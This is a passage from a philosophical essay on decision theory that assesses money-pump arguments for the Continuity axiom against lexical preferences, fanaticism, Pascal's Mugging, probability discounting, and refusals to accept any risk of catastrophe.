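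But if money is finely divisible, Stochastic Leximin violates another of Gustafsson's premises. An agent who follows the rule prefers a coin flip between $1 and $10 to a coin flip between $1 and $5, since both give the same chance of $1 and only the second risks getting $5. If a cent is taken off both prizes in the first flip, the agent prefers the second, because the worst outcome is now $0.99 and only the first flip can produce it. The same happens however small the deduction, so the agent will not pay anything to get the prospect it prefers.

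Stochastic Leximin violates the premise of Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. Gustafsson's probabilistic substitute does not help, because even a slight chance of $0.99 reverses the preference. A critic could therefore suspect that Stochastic Leximin avoids sure loss only because its followers refuse to pay for what they want. The agent who puts expected lives before expected dollars is a better example, because it will always give up some money for a prospect it prefers.

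## Whether an almost certain loss shows irrationality

No fixed series of offers can give a lexical agent a sure loss, so the case against such an agent depends on the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. Under this principle, if a series of trades keeps the fee fixed while the chance of getting anything in return keeps shrinking, a rational agent must stop paying at some point.

### Where the agent has to stop

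Suppose the same cut-off applies to everyone, so that nobody may pay $5 for a chance below one in 10 million. If $5 bought a one-in-20-million chance of saving a city of a million people, it would save 0.05 lives in expectation. That is worth $500,000 to an ordinary agent who values a life at $10 million, so refusing to pay would be bizarre. A lower cut-off leads to the same problem with a larger city.

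Suppose instead that each agent may have its own cut-off, but must apply it to every prize. An ordinary agent can comply only if its utilities have an upper limit. If the best prize is worth 1,000,000 units to it, and $5 is worth 5 units, no chance below one in 200,000 is worth $5. Without an upper limit, any chance, however small, would be worth $5 if the prize were large enough. An agent with unlimited utilities can still satisfy all four axioms when each prospect has finitely many outcomes.

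To spare every ordinary agent, the cut-off must also depend on the prize:

| The cut-off may vary with | Ordinary agents who break the rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Anyone with enough at stake |
| The agent | Agents whose utilities have no upper limit |
| The agent and the prize | None |

Lexical agents break all three versions of the rule. The last version requires that, for any given prize and price, there is some chance above zero at which the agent does not prefer to pay. This premise is Gustafsson's conclusion, Continuity, restricted to cases where the worst outcome is the middle one minus a payment. In the Lexi-Optimist Pump, the agent prefers A⁻ to C and C to C⁻, so Continuity requires some q at which it prefers C to A⁻qC⁻. The rule allows indifference at that q, but Independence then implies that the agent prefers to keep its money at any lower chance.

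### Whether the argument begs the question

The restriction still matters because Gustafsson's derivations show that anyone who violates Continuity but satisfies his other premises also violates it in a case about money (or whatever else the agent pays with). Alchian's candy-bar lover may think it sensible to refuse all risk of death but be less comfortable paying 50 cents to improve their chance of survival by one in a trillion. If they find that payment foolish, they have a reason to reconsider the refusal.

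An agent with cyclic preferences does badly by its own standards, because it pays to end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A, which it prefers. The lexical agent gets the prospect it prefers and would happily make the same trade again, so the trade gives it no reason to think its preferences are irrational. To call the trade a mistake, a critic needs a view about how much a tiny chance should count, which is what the two sides dispute.

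A critic might argue that because paying $5 is a sure loss when the chance is zero, paying must already be irrational at some chance just above zero. This follows only if the rationality of a choice cannot change abruptly as probabilities change. This assumption is in effect Hammond's condition of continuous behaviour, and Hammond conceded that its motivation was unclear for a single decision-maker.

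### Infinite differences

Gustafsson considers the objection that an agent may prefer A to C by an infinite amount, in which case paying for a tiny chance of A does not clearly show irrationality. He replies that such an agent should be willing to pay any finite amount, however large, for any increase in the chance of A, however small, and that this "seems fanatic". Nick Bostrom had called a similar difficulty in ethics the fanaticism problem. Gustafsson concedes in a footnote that infinite differences in preference may justify such behaviour. He concludes that his argument is compelling for agents without rationally permissible infinite differences in preference.

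How much this concedes depends on what an infinite difference is. If we define it by choices among gambles, the difference between A and C is infinite, compared with that between C and C⁻, when the agent would risk C⁻ for any chance of A. Every optimist then has infinite differences by definition. Hausner's theorem extends this to everyone who violates Continuity but keeps the other axioms, because it shows that they all have a lexical ranking, in which a difference on a higher level outweighs any difference on a lower one, at any odds. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the theorem by sorting the intervals between better and worse prospects into classes, which account for the levels of the ranking.

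On this definition, the concession exempts every agent the argument was meant to apply to. Gustafsson could reply that rationality does not allow these infinite differences, but he would need a further argument, since the pumps show only that the agent has them.

The alternative is to define infinite differences without mentioning gambles, for example by asking whether any number of dollars would make up for the certain loss of a life. On such a definition, some agents who violate Continuity see no infinite differences between outcomes. Consider an agent who first maximises the probability of earning at least $50,000 a year, and then maximises expected income. When no risk is involved, it regards the step from $49,999 to $50,000 as about as important as the step from $50,000 to $50,001. Yet it would pay 50 cents to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting $49,999 instead of $50,001, because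 it would then be certain to get $50,000.50, which is above the threshold. It cannot defend the payment by appealing to an infinite difference between these incomes, so the Lexi-Pessimist Pump is still an objection to its preferences.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, doubt that incomes involve infinite differences. If incomes fall by a dollar at a time, it is not obvious that any one step is infinitely bad. They also find it hard to accept that a tiny loss in a more important value should outweigh any gain in a less important one. Giving life a value of 1 and death a value of 0, with nothing in between, does not solve the problem, because the expected values of gambles can still fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

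### Fanaticism without infinite values

Agents who satisfy Continuity can be fanatical too. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses Pascal's Mugging, a case from Bostrom. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises in return to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Suppose Pascal values ten livres as much as ten happy days and thinks there is a one-in-10²⁰ chance that the stranger is telling the truth. The promise is then worth a hundredth of a happy day in expectation, so he refuses. If the stranger multiplies the promise by 10,000 and Pascal finds it no less believable, it is worth 100 days, so he pays.

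Pascal's values are all finite, but he almost certainly loses his ten livres. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a series of trades with a much worse result. Each trade multiplies the possible years of happy life by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999, and an agent who doesn't get them dies immediately. An agent who maximises expected years of happy life accepts every trade, since each one multiplies the expected years by 9.99. After about 50,000 trades, its chance of avoiding an early death is below one in 10²¹. A longer series would make the loss even more likely.

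An almost certain loss therefore does not distinguish agents who violate Continuity from those who don't. The remaining difference is that the ordinary agent needs ever larger prizes as the chances shrink, while the same prize is enough for the lexical agent however small the chance. It is not obvious why this should make only one of them irrational. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) makes a related point about theories of infinite value, including its own. These theories are fanatical, but similar problems arise with large finite values, so the solution may not lie in how a theory handles infinity.

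Nor do philosophers agree that fanaticism is a mistake. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, recommending that people give up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- It is timid, permitting people to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
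- It violates Transitivity.

Alchian's candy-bar lover is timid, because no number of candy bars would persuade them to accept a slightly higher risk of death. But accepting Continuity does not solve the problem, because agents who follow expected utility theory can be reckless if their utilities have no upper limit, and timid if they do.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that avoiding fanaticism has severe drawbacks, such as having to either rank structurally identical pairs of lotteries inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) examines arguments on both sides. So Gustafsson's reply needs more support than the word "fanatic" gives it. A general case against fanaticism would also count against ordinary agents whose utilities have no upper limit.

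### Ignoring small probabilities

One response to Pascal's Mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen calls this Probability Discounting and shows that it can also violate Continuity. Suppose an agent ignores every chance below one in 1,000 and otherwise maximises expected dollars. It prefers a one-in-1,000 chance of $10 million, which it values at $10,000, to a certain $1,000, and prefers $1,000 to nothing. But any further risk of getting nothing would push the chance of $10 million below the threshold, and the agent would prefer the $1,000. It is therefore a pessimist about these three prospects.

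Suppose the agent's chance of $10 million falls short of one in 1,000 by one in a billion. An exploiter offers to add the missing one in a billion for $5,000. The agent accepts, because it values its current chance at nothing and the improved chance at $10,000. An ordinary agent who values money in proportion to its amount would pay at most one cent for the improvement. The discounter would still pay $5,000 if the missing chance were one in a trillion.

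Kosonen then changes the threshold so that the agent ignores a chance of exactly one in 1,000 but counts any higher chance. The agent now satisfies Continuity, because any chance that counts can shrink slightly and still count. It still violates Mixture Continuity, because its preference jumps at exactly one in 1,000. The exploiter can also still charge $5,000 to raise the chance from exactly one in 1,000 by one in a billion. Satisfying Continuity therefore doesn't protect agents like this, who also violate Independence, from the pump.

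Kosonen shows that the agent also violates Continuity in another way if it wants to avoid choosing a prospect that is worse in one possible state and better in none. Suppose two prospects differ only in the size of a prize whose probability is below the threshold. The agent values them equally, so it needs a tie-breaking rule that favours the larger prize. With that rule, it prefers the prospect with the larger prize when the two are otherwise identical, but switches to the other if the larger prize comes with any extra risk of getting nothing. The exploiter profits less from this violation, because the agent pays only if the improbable state occurs.

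Kosonen does not find the Continuity pump very worrying, because the agent is "at least paying for something", a small increase in the probability of a good outcome. She adds that agents with unbounded utilities are open to schemes almost as close to pure exploitation, as Pascal's Mugging illustrates. Unlike those agents, though, discounters pay a fixed sum for arbitrarily small changes in probability. This is especially awkward because they wanted to ignore small probabilities and end up caring a great deal about small differences between them. Discounters could lower the price they pay by giving less weight to probabilities just above the threshold, but the exploiter could make up for that by offering a larger prize.

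The same agents face a more serious problem because they violate Independence. The agent with the one-in-1,000 threshold prefers a coin flip for $10 million to a certain $1 million. Suppose it instead has a 0.15% chance of getting whichever of these it chooses. Choosing the coin flip then gives it a 0.075% chance of $10 million, which it ignores, while choosing the $1 million gives it a 0.15% chance of that amount, which it counts. Its preference therefore reverses, and this exposes it to a sure loss in Gustafsson's pump for Independence. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that this pump undermines the case for discounting small probabilities. The pump does not work on lexical agents, because they satisfy Independence.

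### Everyday risks

Textbooks often defend Continuity by appealing to everyday risks, such as crossing a road for a small gain. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson follows Arrhenius and Rabinowicz in replying that taking such risks does not make it irrational to refuse them. He adds that people may not think of the danger when they cross.

Repeated refusals are harder to defend. Suppose someone turns down a dollar a million times, each time to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. They give up $1 million to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this kind of objection challenging, but reply that a single decision can be rational even if it would be irrational to adopt it as a general policy.

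This reply does not help much against Gustafsson. If the limit principle concerns a whole family of trades, it applies to a disposition to pay at every chance, which is closer to a general policy than to a single decision. A lexical agent who puts survival first would also endorse the policy, since it would rather lose the $1 million than accept the one-in-a-million risk. The agent has to defend losing the $1 million as well as each refusal.

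### From small losses to disasters

In 2001, Larry Temkin argued that refusing all risk of disaster conflicts with more modest judgements. His argument, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report it, uses a series of annual incomes that starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero. A large enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to compensate for a small risk of losing one. But for someone well off, no chance of an extra dollar seems worth any risk of losing everything. Temkin argued that these judgements are inconsistent, given Transitivity and the principle that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good.

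Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a flaw in the proof. It assumes that real numbers represent the values of outcomes and that a lottery's value is its expected value, and these assumptions already imply Continuity. They offer a better proof. Take five outcomes in descending order, a to e:

1. Suppose that Continuity holds for neighbouring outcomes. Then b is as good as some gamble between a and c, c is as good as some gamble between b and d, and d is as good as some gamble between c and e.
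2. Replace d, in the gamble equivalent to c, with the gamble between c and e. The result is as good as c and carries some risk of e.
3. Replace c, in the gamble equivalent to b, with this new gamble. The result is as good as b, carries some risk of e, and can at best yield a.

If each of the original gambles has a 10% chance of the worse outcome, the final risk of e is one in 1,000. A longer series makes the risk smaller, but never zero. So anyone who accepts the premises must be willing to run some risk of disaster for at most a small improvement. According to Stefánsson, *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom* (Jensen 2012) also shows that, given Transitivity and Independence, Continuity for neighbouring outcomes implies Continuity in general.

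Arrhenius and Rabinowicz respond by rejecting Continuity even for neighbouring outcomes. Somewhere in the series, incomes stop being satisfactory, and they think someone could reasonably refuse to risk an unsatisfactory income for the sake of another dollar. Because the boundary is vague, Continuity doesn't clearly fail at any particular step, so it seems to hold at every step. They compare this to the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

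The agent who wants at least $50,000 illustrates a problem with this solution. If the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory incomes falls just below $50,000, an agent whose first priority is always to stay above that line will pay 50 cents to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of being two dollars worse off. This payment is no more sensible if the line is vague, though it is then harder to say at which incomes the agent would make it.

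Stefánsson looks for a compromise that does without Independence. If someone wants to maximise a continuous quantity such as lifetime income, a higher chance of the better prize in a gamble can plausibly make up for a slightly worse version of the other prize. Together with Transitivity and Continuity for neighbouring outcomes, this trade-off principle again implies accepting some risk of the worst outcome for the smallest improvement. Stefánsson therefore applies the trade-off principle and Continuity for neighbouring outcomes only above a threshold of catastrophe, and adds that a large enough improvement can justify some risk of catastrophe.

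Stefánsson's example has ten outcomes, of which only the lowest is catastrophic. An improvement must span at least seven ranks to justify any risk of catastrophe. The agent would therefore accept some risk of catastrophe to move from the third-lowest outcome to the best, but none to move from the second best to the best. It trades off risks among the other nine outcomes in the ordinary way.

An agent with complete and transitive preferences could not have these attitudes and also satisfy Independence. Its ordinary trade-offs among the nine outcomes would make the improvement from second best to best worth some finite fraction of the improvement from third lowest to best. Since it accepts some risk of catastrophe for the larger improvement, it would have to accept a suitably smaller risk for the smaller one. Stefánsson rejects Independence on other grounds, but an agent who follows this compromise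 gives up the axiom that protects lexical agents from a sure loss.
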